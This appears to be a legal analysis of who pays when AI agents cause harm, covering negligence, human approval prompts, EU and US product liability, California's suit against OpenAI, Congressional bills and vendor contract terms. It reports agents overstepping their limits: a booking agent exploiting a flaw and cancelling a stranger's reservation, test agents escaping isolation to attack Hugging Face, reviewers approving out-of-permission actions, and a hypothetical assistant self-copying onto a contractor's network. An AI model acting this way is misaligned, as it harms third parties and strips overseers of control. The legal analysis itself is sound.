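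A firm that keeps human approval can still face a claim. The Taskforce believes professionals may be negligent for failing to use AI. Its example, reported by Mills & Reeve, is an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for anomalies in a very large volume of similar transactions. By the same reasoning, a retailer whose tired clerk approves hundreds of refunds by hand could be careless for not having software compare the account numbers.

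Removing human approval is probably not a breach in itself. Whether it becomes one depends on what the agent can do, whom it can hurt and what check replaces the person.

| What the agent does without approval | Probable answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edits project files in a sandbox | Not careless | The firm can inspect and undo the edits |
| Deletes data from a live system | Careless, unless another check is at least as good | The vendor advises human review, and few actions need it |
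| Sends $200 refunds to new accounts | Depends on payment limits and alerts | The harm reaches outsiders, but a clerk may see little wrong |
| Produces legal advice for a client | Careless | Professionals have to check their work |

Little case law supports these predictions. The refund agent's case is the hardest to predict. On the facts given, the retailer's biggest problem is that it ran the agent all weekend with no alert for failed payments and nobody on duty.

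### Would approval have prevented the loss?

A claimant who proves carelessness must still prove that it caused the harm. Noema notes that claimants suing AI developers must prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the injury, and the same ordinarily applies to deployers. Civil courts decide such questions on the balance of probabilities, so the caterer must show a better than 50% chance that a clerk would have stopped the payment.

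Defendants can therefore use the low catch rates to argue both that approval wasn't worth requiring and that it wouldn't have helped. If a clerk had a 13.6% chance of stopping the payment to the caterer, the caterer loses on causation even if the retailer should have had a clerk, whereas at 60% the caterer wins on that point. Much would depend on what kind of clerk the court imagined. The court should imagine a reasonably careful one, because otherwise a firm could overload its approvers until they caught almost nothing and then use their failures as its defence.

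A run of errors can make causation easier to prove. Suppose a clerk has a 13.6% chance of noticing each misdirected payment and halts all refunds after finding one. If the chances are independent, the clerk has a 52% chance of noticing at least one of the first five. Anyone who received a later payment could then show that human approval would probably have prevented the error, although the first recipient couldn't. But the chances may not be independent. If one clerk in seven catches nearly everything and the others catch nothing, seeing hundreds of bad payments hardly improves the odds that a given clerk will notice one.

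The parties could try to settle the point by experiment. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce expects experts to run simulations with different inputs or guardrails. For instance, the retailer's clerks could review a copy of the weekend's payments, though they would probably pay more attention than usual during a lawsuit.

When such a test isn't possible, the outcome can depend on the firm's records. Mandagere describes an English principle under which a court judges the claimant's evidence generously, and the defendant's critically, if the defendant's breach of duty made the facts hard to prove. A retailer that removed its clerk and kept no proper log of what the agent saw could lose an argument it would have won with a better record. Keeping a detailed log is cheap compared with paying for human approval, and Zweifel-Keegan argues that firms will need one to withstand FTC scrutiny.

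English courts can relax the usual test for causation where several wrongdoers contribute to one harm. In the Taskforce's example, as retold by Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, two waste plants, one using only human staff and the other using AI, discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. A claimant may need to show only that each plant materially contributed to the damage. This could help claimants where a vendor and a deployer were both careless, but less where the only complaint is that the firm had no person approving the agent's actions.

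### Oversight required by statute

Some statutes require human oversight directly, so a claimant or regulator would not have to argue about reasonable care. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override or stop the system and to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

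These duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring and lending, and Axios reported in August 2026 that the high-risk rules had not yet taken effect. The duties would not cover most coding agents or a refund agent. They also would not compensate anyone directly, because regulators enforce them with fines. The EU has dropped its separate proposal for a directive on AI liability.

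Colorado's 2024 AI law, as originally passed, gave narrower protection. If a high-risk AI system was used to refuse someone a job or a loan, for example, that person could appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 after failing to agree on amendments, so a firm with customers in Colorado needs to check which version applies.

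Neither the EU rules nor Colorado's law, as written, requires a person to approve each action in advance. A firm could meet the EU rules by having someone with the skill and authority to stop the system, and Colorado's law provides for an appeal after the decision. The firm could therefore comply with both and still let its agents act without approval prompts.

### The moral crumple zone

A firm may also keep an approval step mainly because it gives people somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the person nearest an automated system may be blamed for its failure despite having had little control over what it did. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

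In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who police said had been streaming a television show, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been careless, but Uber had created a job that consisted mostly of watching the car drive itself.

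Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, asks whether the employer, the developer or the human resources employee "supervising" an AI system should pay if the system discriminates against a job applicant. An employee who approves hundreds of an agent's actions a day is in a similar position. The log will record that a named person approved the harmful action, but not that the prompt displayed only a single line of code or was the three-hundredth that day.

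Keeping a nominal human approver doesn't protect the employer much in a claim for damages. The employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence, so the approver's presence makes the claimant's case easier. The employee may still lose a job or a professional licence. The employer gains more outside court, where it can describe the accident as human error and leave its system unchanged.

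An approval prompt may help the vendor more than the retailer. Contributory negligence reduces a claimant's damages, and one of the Taskforce's examples is a commercial user who fails to intervene when errors first emerge. If the retailer sued its vendor over the misdirected refunds, the vendor could point to every payment that a clerk had approved. If there had been no clerk, the vendor would have to argue that the retailer should have employed one.

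Legislators can prevent this by saying in advance that the nominal supervisor isn't responsible. According to the think tank interface, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the manufacturer or software developer, rather than the person in charge, criminally liable for the way a car drives while it is driving itself. The law can draw this line because a car is either in self-driving mode or not, whereas an agent that asks for approval of only some actions has no such clear boundary.

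### A gym class and its waiting list

An individual who uses an agent is also a deployer. In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on Andrew, an employee of an AI company, who used OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, with Anthropic's Claude to try to get a place in a popular morning gym class. The agent allegedly found a flaw in the gym's booking software and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed (Sharma, 2026, *AI agent hacks gym booking system*).

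Andrew then asked the agent to move him up a waiting list. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent discovered that the software let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. ASD notes that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

The stranger could have a negligence claim, but it would hardly be worth bringing, because the loss was a place in a queue for a gym class. The claim would be serious if the same thing happened with a hospital appointment. Andrew could say that nobody expects a booking assistant to break into a booking system. But a second exploit was foreseeable if Andrew already knew how the agent had made the earlier bookings. Andrew's request was also risky, because a person moves up a waiting list only when somebody ahead drops out or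 loses their place. The gym would have a further argument if its terms of use prohibited this kind of access, because Andrew presumably had a contract with it.

Hacking laws fit the case less well. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer, and Zweifel-Keegan reports testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm that such laws are poorly equipped to deal with what agents do. Andrew intended to get into a gym class, not to exploit a flaw. If an approval prompt had stated plainly that the agent was about to cancel another customer's reservation, Andrew could have refused and the stranger would have kept the place. Clicking "approve" would have meant choosing the harm knowingly, which would have been much harder to call an accident. A user who turns the prompts off gives up the chance to prevent such harm but may find it easier to deny having intended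 it.

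## When the developer of the agent or model is liable

The caterer with the frozen bank account could try to sue the company that sold the refund agent or the company that trained its model, although it has never dealt with either. A negligence claim would meet much the same obstacles as one against the retailer, and the evidence would be inside a company the caterer may never have heard of. Product liability looks more promising because the caterer would have to prove that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. However, courts and legislators developed product liability mainly for dangerous physical goods, and it compensates injury and property damage far more readily than lost money.

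### Who counts as the manufacturer of an agent

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive, and lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the old one. Member states must write the new rules into national law, and the rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Agents sold earlier stay under the old rules. Vendors update cloud-based agents every few weeks, so courts may have to decide when an updated agent becomes a new product.

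Software now counts as a product under EU law, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone programs, software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. The English rules are much narrower, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reads them as covering AI only when it is inside a physical product.

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, sells it under their own name or makes it for their own use. The agent vendor is therefore the manufacturer of the refund agent. The model developer is the manufacturer of a component, and is liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. A retailer that built its own agent would be a manufacturer too. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue its importer or authorised representative. If several companies are liable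 for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A vendor that builds such software into a commercial agent is still liable for defects in the agent and can't use the developer's exemption as a defence. This partly answers Axios's question about who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model.

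### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective under the Directive if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, how it interacts with other products and whether it keeps learning after release. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

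One mistake does not necessarily make an agent defective, since people know that both software and clerks make them. A claimant would have a stronger case if they identified a weakness in the design. For example, online retailers often change their web forms, so a vendor should expect such changes, and an agent that scrambles account numbers whenever a form changes looks unsafe for its ordinary use.

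The court also considers whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed at that purpose, which could matter for automated reviewers. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Codex's reviewer approved 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's permission. A claimant would compare it to a smoke alarm that stays silent in most fires. OpenAI could reply that nobody is entitled to expect a reviewer to enforce limits the user never stated. This reply is fairly strong if the agent broke an unwritten rule about whose files to delete, but much weaker if the reviewer approved a plainly destructive command.

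According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the Directive's articles), warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe. If an agent's default settings let it delete a user's files without asking, advice to turn on human approval would help the vendor's case but might not be enough to avoid liability.

### Proving the defect and its effects

Suppose a student in Lyon uses a coding agent for a hobby project, and ten years of family photos disappear from a folder. The student's only evidence is the empty folder and a short chat history, while the vendor has the full session record, the automated reviewer's decisions and any similar complaints from other users.

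The student has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. If the student presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected. If the vendor fails to comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also presumes a defect if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

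Once the student proves a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the student only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The recitals mention cases where the claimant would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log showing that another program deleted the photos.

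The vendor can also argue that the student was partly at fault. A court may reduce the compensation if the student turned on bypass mode despite a clear warning, or approved a prompt that named the folder.

Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although member states may restrict this defence. A vendor would struggle to use it for overeager deletions because they are already well documented. The vendor also can't escape liability by arguing that the defect only appeared with a later update if the vendor controlled that update.

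### The losses that fall outside the Directive

Only natural persons, not companies, can claim for their own damage. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* also describes the rules as covering damage to natural persons. The Directive limits compensation to three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property other than the defective product itself; and destroyed or corrupted data.

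Professional losses are mostly excluded, but the exclusion is broader for data than for property. Property is excluded only if the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes, so a laptop used for both work and family life is covered. Data is excluded if the owner uses it for professional purposes at all. If an agent wiped a freelance designer's laptop, the designer could claim for family photos but not for client files, which would probably be worth more.

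Pure economic loss does not by itself create liability under the Directive, according to a recital, but a claimant can recover lost earnings that result from a covered injury.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's $40,000 in misdirected refunds | No | The claimant is a company and the loss is purely financial |
| The customer's $35 overdraft fee | No | The loss is purely financial |
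| The caterer's $3,000 lost booking | No | The loss is purely financial, even if the caterer trades as an individual |
| A company's live database, as at PocketOS | No | The claimant is a company and the data is professional |
| The student's family photos | Yes | The data is private |
| Burns and lost earnings after an agent overheats a home boiler | Yes | The financial loss follows from an injury |

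The refund agent's vendor therefore owes nothing under the Directive for any of the three losses, even though the agent is a product, the vendor is its manufacturer and the agent's handling of account numbers may well be defective. Even the student's claim may be small, because the student has lost little or nothing if a free backup exists, and compensation for distress depends on national law.

The caterer would need national fault-based law instead. French law is fairly generous in compensating purely financial loss caused by fault, while German negligence law usually doesn't cover it. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and the AI's output. The Commission withdrew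 the proposal in 2025 after finding no prospect of agreement.

The proposal would have helped the caterer only a little, because a refund agent is unlikely to be a high-risk system and the caterer would still have had to prove fault. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had criticised the proposal for requiring proof of fault and called for strict liability for general-purpose AI. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for EU liability rules after recent incidents with agents, including harm during testing, before any product is on sale.

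### Product liability in the United States

Product liability in the US is mainly state law, and courts haven't settled whether software is a product. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary that many courts follow, starts from tangible goods but allows courts to treat other things similarly. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a risk-scoring algorithm used in New Jersey bail decisions was not a product under that state's law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The Florida approach seems the better fit for an agent that moves money, because such an agent resembles an app with a faulty design more than a book with bad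 advice.

Under the Restatement's test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The caterer might propose that a clerk approve every payment to a new account. On the earlier figures, that pays for itself only if more than one $200 refund in 160 goes wrong, so the vendor could argue that it isn't reasonable. A better proposal would be ordinary software that compares the number the customer typed with the number on the payment, at almost no cost per refund. Human approval is a more convincing alternative for rare and destructive actions such as deleting a live database, because it could save a company and takes only a few seconds.

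Some states use other tests. In California, a claimant can argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Shifting the burden of proof helps someone suing over an agent, because the vendor knows much more about the design.

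A claim for failure to warn requires a foreseeable risk that reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced. A vendor that clearly tells retailers to keep a person approving payments has a good defense against a retailer's claim. But the warning never reaches the caterer, who couldn't have acted on it anyway. The Restatement also treats a warning as a poor substitute for a reasonable safer design.

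Even a proven defect may not help the caterer, because US product liability generally excludes pure economic loss. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected a product liability claim under maritime law by companies whose ship turbines had damaged only themselves, and left such losses to contract law. Most states follow a similar rule. A business that pays for an agent that doesn't work must usually rely on the contract the vendor wrote.

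Strangers who sue in negligence face a related limit. After the 2015 Aliso Canyon gas leak, thousands of people left their homes near Los Angeles, and local businesses lost customers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that those businesses couldn't recover purely economic losses in negligence. The court worried about where such liability would end. California makes an exception for some special relationships, such as when a transaction was intended to affect the claimant. The retailer's payment was never intended for the caterer, so the exception probably wouldn't apply.

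Liability is less clear if an agent deletes a stranger's files. A claimant would call that property damage, but US courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would at least settle whether AI is a product. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would let the federal attorney general, state attorneys general and private claimants sue AI developers for defective design, failure to warn or breach of an express warranty, or because a system was unreasonably dangerous. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* adds that the bill covers AI components inside larger systems, which would include the model inside the refund agent.

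### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents running on those models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. According to California's attorney general, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

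Hugging Face was a third party to the test, as the caterer was to the refund. It wasn't OpenAI's customer in the test and had no opportunity to approve or refuse anything. But here OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, so there was no retailer to share the blame with. OpenAI chose the models, the task, the environment and the level of supervision.

Product liability law is hard to apply to this case because OpenAI was not selling the experimental models. Under the EU Directive, a manufacturer isn't liable for a product that it hasn't placed on the market or put into service. Hugging Face couldn't claim under the Directive anyway, because it is a company. US product liability also depends on commercial distribution. A developer can therefore face stricter liability for a finished product than for an experimental model with fewer safeguards, even though the experimental model may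 be more dangerous to outsiders.

Hugging Face would have to rely mainly on negligence or on laws against unauthorised access. Stan (2026) observes in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law would be clear if a person had done the hacking, but that no one can yet say who is liable for an autonomous agent. Hacking laws often require intent, and OpenAI presumably didn't intend the attack. Negligence doesn't require intent. Hugging Face would have a better claim than the caterer because an intrusion into a company's own servers looks more like interference with property than a lost booking does, but it would still need to prove what OpenAI did wrong.

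### California's case against OpenAI

State officials began investigating within weeks. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, after joining a multistate letter demanding transparency. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws. It alleges that OpenAI violated the unfair competition law by misleading customers and the public with promises of secure testing and robust monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares, because it endangers any computer connected to the internet.

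The complaint rejects the idea of a "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". This follows the same reasoning as AB 316, California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy. The attorney general's argument has several steps:

1. OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and often took destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task.
2. It deliberately omitted or removed, during testing, safeguards that it uses in released models.
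3. It relied on a testing environment with exploitable flaws and didn't supervise it properly.
4. In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

The fourth allegation is probably the most damaging. A court could excuse a company for not predicting the first escape, but would find it much harder to excuse one that continued testing despite evidence of earlier escapes. According to the complaint, OpenAI has also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only the incidents OpenAI knew about before July support foreseeability. Those discovered later are better evidence that the danger continues, which matters for an injunction.

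Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from allegedly risky practices. The state also seeks civil penalties. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, which would hardly matter to OpenAI. Counting each misled customer could produce a far larger sum. Neither penalties nor surrendered profits would by themselves compensate Hugging Face.

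An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. The first part of this reply may help the state, because OpenAI will struggle to call the attack unforeseeable if every major lab knew about the problem. OpenAI could still argue that its precautions were in line with those of competent rivals, which is relevant to whether it behaved unreasonably.

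The nuisance claim is the more uncertain of the two. California courts have applied public nuisance broadly, and in *People v. ConAgra* (2017) an appeals court largely upheld a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes. But OpenAI can argue that one attack on one company doesn't interfere with a right shared by the public. The state answers that the continuing tests are the danger, and that internet users shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments.

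### Negligence or strict liability

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new AI rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks both support holding developers financially responsible. But Eastland finds few precedents on who pays for the damage an agent causes or how careful a developer has to be. Much of the dispute is about whether a claimant should have to prove carelessness.

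The best argument for strict liability is that outsiders struggle to prove carelessness because they can't see what a developer did wrong. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is accurate, even a state attorney general has struggled to get the necessary evidence, and a caterer with a $3,000 loss would have little chance of getting it.

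Supporters of a negligence rule can reply that courts could solve this problem by changing the rules of evidence. The EU's disclosure orders and presumptions do this without making developers pay for every accident, and a judge may sometimes infer fault from the accident itself. This reply is good for claims large enough to justify a lawsuit, but weaker for small losses, because a dispute over disclosure can easily cost more than $3,000.

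Strict liability would also make developers pay for harm that reasonable care can't prevent. This matters for agents because nobody knows how to make them stay within their instructions every time. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, the law professor who had testified on hacking laws, said existing tort law is flexible enough to apply to AI but still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

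The strongest objection is that developers don't control how people use their agents. The refund agent's vendor didn't decide to run it all weekend with no alert for bounced payments. If the vendor had to pay for every misdirected refund, the retailer would have less reason to employ a clerk or set a payment limit. Liability can follow control more closely if courts divide it. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model product liability bill under which a claimant could recover the whole loss from a developer, distributor or deployer, and each one's share would depend on its actual contribution to the harm. Courts would then have to examine the retailer's conduct, which makes this less simple than strict liability, but the caterer could be paid before the companies settled their shares.

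Courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability on their own. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Axios, expects them to refuse if they consider AI socially useful. He argues that negligence law can still push developers to test better, as it has in computer security. US courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider whether it remains seriously risky despite reasonable care and whether it is common. Using agents to write code or send refunds is becoming too common to qualify. Testing an experimental model that can attack other companies' computers is much more likely to qualify.

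The Future of Life Institute's model strict liability bill makes a similar distinction, applying only to developers of the most advanced AI models and only to catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. A developer therefore couldn't defeat a claim by showing that a person had approved the agent's actions. The caterer could not recover anything under the bill, because a lost wedding booking is not catastrophic harm.

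The case for strict liability is stronger for the Hugging Face attack than for the refunds. OpenAI controlled the whole test and was the only party that could have prevented the escape, so making it pay would not have made a deployer careless. The refund error involved a vendor, a retailer and whoever changed the form, and holding one of them liable for everything would give the others less reason to be careful.

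### Proposals in Congress

Federal proposals differ mainly in what the victim would have to prove.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | Basis of liability |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers | Defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product |
| Trump America AI Act, a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn | Developers and deployers | Breach of a duty to prevent foreseeable harm |
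| Bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy | Developers and users | Reckless design or reckless deployment |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Developers | A model's unintended actions against third parties |

The Hawley–Murphy bill, a response to the recent hacking incidents, would create both civil and criminal liability (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness, but the bill could still help where existing hacking laws require an intention that nobody had. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

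The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the caterer's situation. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the draft's only Republican backer, released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

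The attack on Hugging Face and the payment to the caterer are both, in ordinary language, unintended actions against third parties. The clause would be most valuable if it applied without proof of carelessness and covered purely financial loss, because the caterer's claim fails elsewhere on those two points. It would also have to separate the model developer's responsibility from the vendor's. If the vendor's software scrambled the digits before they reached the model, making the model developer pay would not prevent the next error.

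"Unintended" is also difficult to apply. Andrew, the man with the gym-booking agent, intended to move up the waiting list but presumably didn't intend the agent to remove a stranger from it. If only the user's goal counts, a developer can call the result intended and blame the user. If the specific action counts, the developer may have to pay whenever a user gives a risky instruction and then declines to supervise. A clear approval prompt would help show whether the user intended the action, so developers liable under the second interpretation would have a new reason to keep such prompts.

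Some legislators favour less liability. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes a bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis that would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed information about their models' training and specifications. Disclosure could help a deployer choose a safer agent, but the caterer doesn't choose the agent, so if the protection covered its claim, the caterer would bear the loss again. At the September hearing, several Republican senators put more weight on competing with China than on new rules. None of these proposals has become law.

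### Making the agent itself pay

Some scholars want the law to act on agents as well as on the people behind them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) begin *How to Count AIs* with the practical problem of working out which AI did what. In their example, a person taps "yes" when an assistant offers to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Several AI systems contributed, some of them no longer exist, and the person's single tap was the only approval for everything they did.

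Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems, thin and thick identification. Thin identification means tracing each action to a responsible human. Thick identification means separating AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty reaches the unit that caused the harm. They argue that holding humans liable won't be enough once agents run for long periods and make many decisions that nobody reviews.

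Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Every legally valid action would carry a digital certificate, so a victim could trace it to the A-corp and then to its owners. They argue that losing a lawsuit would make an A-corp's goals harder to achieve, because AI systems need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal. The AI systems running it, conscious or not, would therefore have a reason to avoid causing harm, and badly managed A-corps would eventually run out of resources.

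A judgment against an agent is worthless today, because an agent isn't a legal person and owns nothing. An A-corp could pay a judgment, but only if somebody put enough money into it. Suppose the retailer placed its refund agent in an A-corp with $5,000, and ten strangers each lost $3,000 through frozen accounts. Their claims would total $30,000, but the A-corp could pay each of them only about $500. Unless the law also made the retailer pay as the A-corp's owner, the retailer would have capped its losses at $5,000 and would have even less reason to employ a clerk.

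Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, owners could be held liable where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. That protects the strangers better, but the strangers would again have to prove what the retailer should have done. Another remedy would be to require a minimum amount of capital, though legislators would have to guess in advance how much harm a given agent might cause.

The proposal also works better for some harms than others. The threat of losing money might deter an AI system that would otherwise break into another company's computers to complete a task. But the refund agent had no reason to pay the caterer and no sign that it had made a mistake, so the threat of a penalty would not have prevented that transfer. The threat could have helped only if it had led whoever ran the A-corp to spend some of its money beforehand on checking account numbers.

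## How contracts divide losses between vendors and customers

A business that loses money through a faulty agent has few claims outside its contract with the vendor, since product liability law rarely covers purely financial loss. Vendors draft these contracts, and many customers accept them by clicking a button or starting to use the product. The standard terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, the coding-tool company Anysphere and the cloud provider Railway cap the vendor's liability for most losses at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. These vendors indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, such as copyright claims, but not against harm from an agent's actions.

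### Standard terms compared

The four sets of terms have different dates. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* were on its website in November 2026, and *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, by the document-tracking service ConductAtlas, gives their effective date as June 2025. Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, for businesses that use the coding agent Cursor (which Anysphere now calls Grok Build), was also online in November. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) dates from 29 January. OpenAI's services agreement is the May 2025 version, but ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* records the same exclusion of indirect losses in August 2026.

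| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anysphere | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | None | Matches its documentation in all material respects | Substantially matches its documentation | Reasonable efforts to reach 99.5% uptime |
| Most the vendor normally pays | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Liability for lost data | None if the loss is indirect | Not mentioned separately | None | None |
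| Effect of the vendor's gross negligence | No stated exception | Lifts the cap and the exclusions | Lifts the cap only | Lifts the cap and the exclusions |
| Indemnity for customers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |

Anthropic, Cognition and OpenAI all make the customer responsible for what their AI produces. Anthropic leaves it to the customer to decide "where human review is appropriate", and Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* use almost the same words. OpenAI makes the customer solely responsible for all use of the output. These clauses seem designed for text that somebody reads before using it, so they are an awkward fit for an agent that acts immediately. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) deal with agents more directly. The user is responsible for all "Actions", including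 operating software and processing data, and should not rely on Actions without checking them.

Of the four vendors, only Anysphere has a clause about running code without approval. If a customer turns on a Cursor feature that runs code "without manual review or confirmation", the customer assumes all the associated risks, including outages and data loss, and must provide its own safeguards, testing and monitoring. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, for users without a business agreement, contain the same clause. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Anysphere had already made users bear all the risks of using Cursor's suggestions.

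The clause on automatic running probably makes little difference to who pays for lost data, because Anysphere excludes liability for it whether or not somebody approved the command. A customer that keeps human approval still bears nearly all of its own loss.

Exclusions can matter more than the cap. Lawyers distinguish direct losses, which follow naturally from a failure, from indirect or consequential losses, which depend on the customer's particular circumstances. If an agent deletes a shop's database, the cost of rebuilding it is usually a direct loss. The shop's lost sales could be either, and companies often go to court over the difference. Anthropic lists lost data among its examples of indirect loss, so a customer could argue that Anthropic still owes the direct cost of rebuilding, up to the cap. Anysphere excludes lost data, revenue and profits "whether direct or indirect", so a Cursor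 customer whose database is deleted could be entitled to nothing.

Some of these limits don't apply if the vendor is grossly negligent, meaning it shows an extreme lack of care. In that case, OpenAI and Railway lift both the cap and the exclusions. Anysphere lifts only the cap, so under its wording a customer still couldn't claim compensation for lost data.

Vendors accept the least liability for new features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap its liability for beta and preview products at $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. OpenAI and Anysphere accept no liability for theirs. If Anthropic's terms were the same during auto mode's preview in March 2026, a business that replaced its human approvers with auto mode that month could have recovered at most $1,000 if auto mode missed a destructive command.

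### What the indemnities cover

None of the four companies promises in its standard terms to reimburse a customer for a claim like the caterer's. They do promise to defend customers against claims that the product infringes intellectual property, and they exempt that promise from the cap. OpenAI's *Service Terms* exclude its synthetic voice product from this protection.

Vendors probably find liability for copyright claims easier to accept because they chose the training data and can estimate the risk. The cost of an agent's mistake depends much more on the customer, who decides what the agent can access and what tasks to give it.

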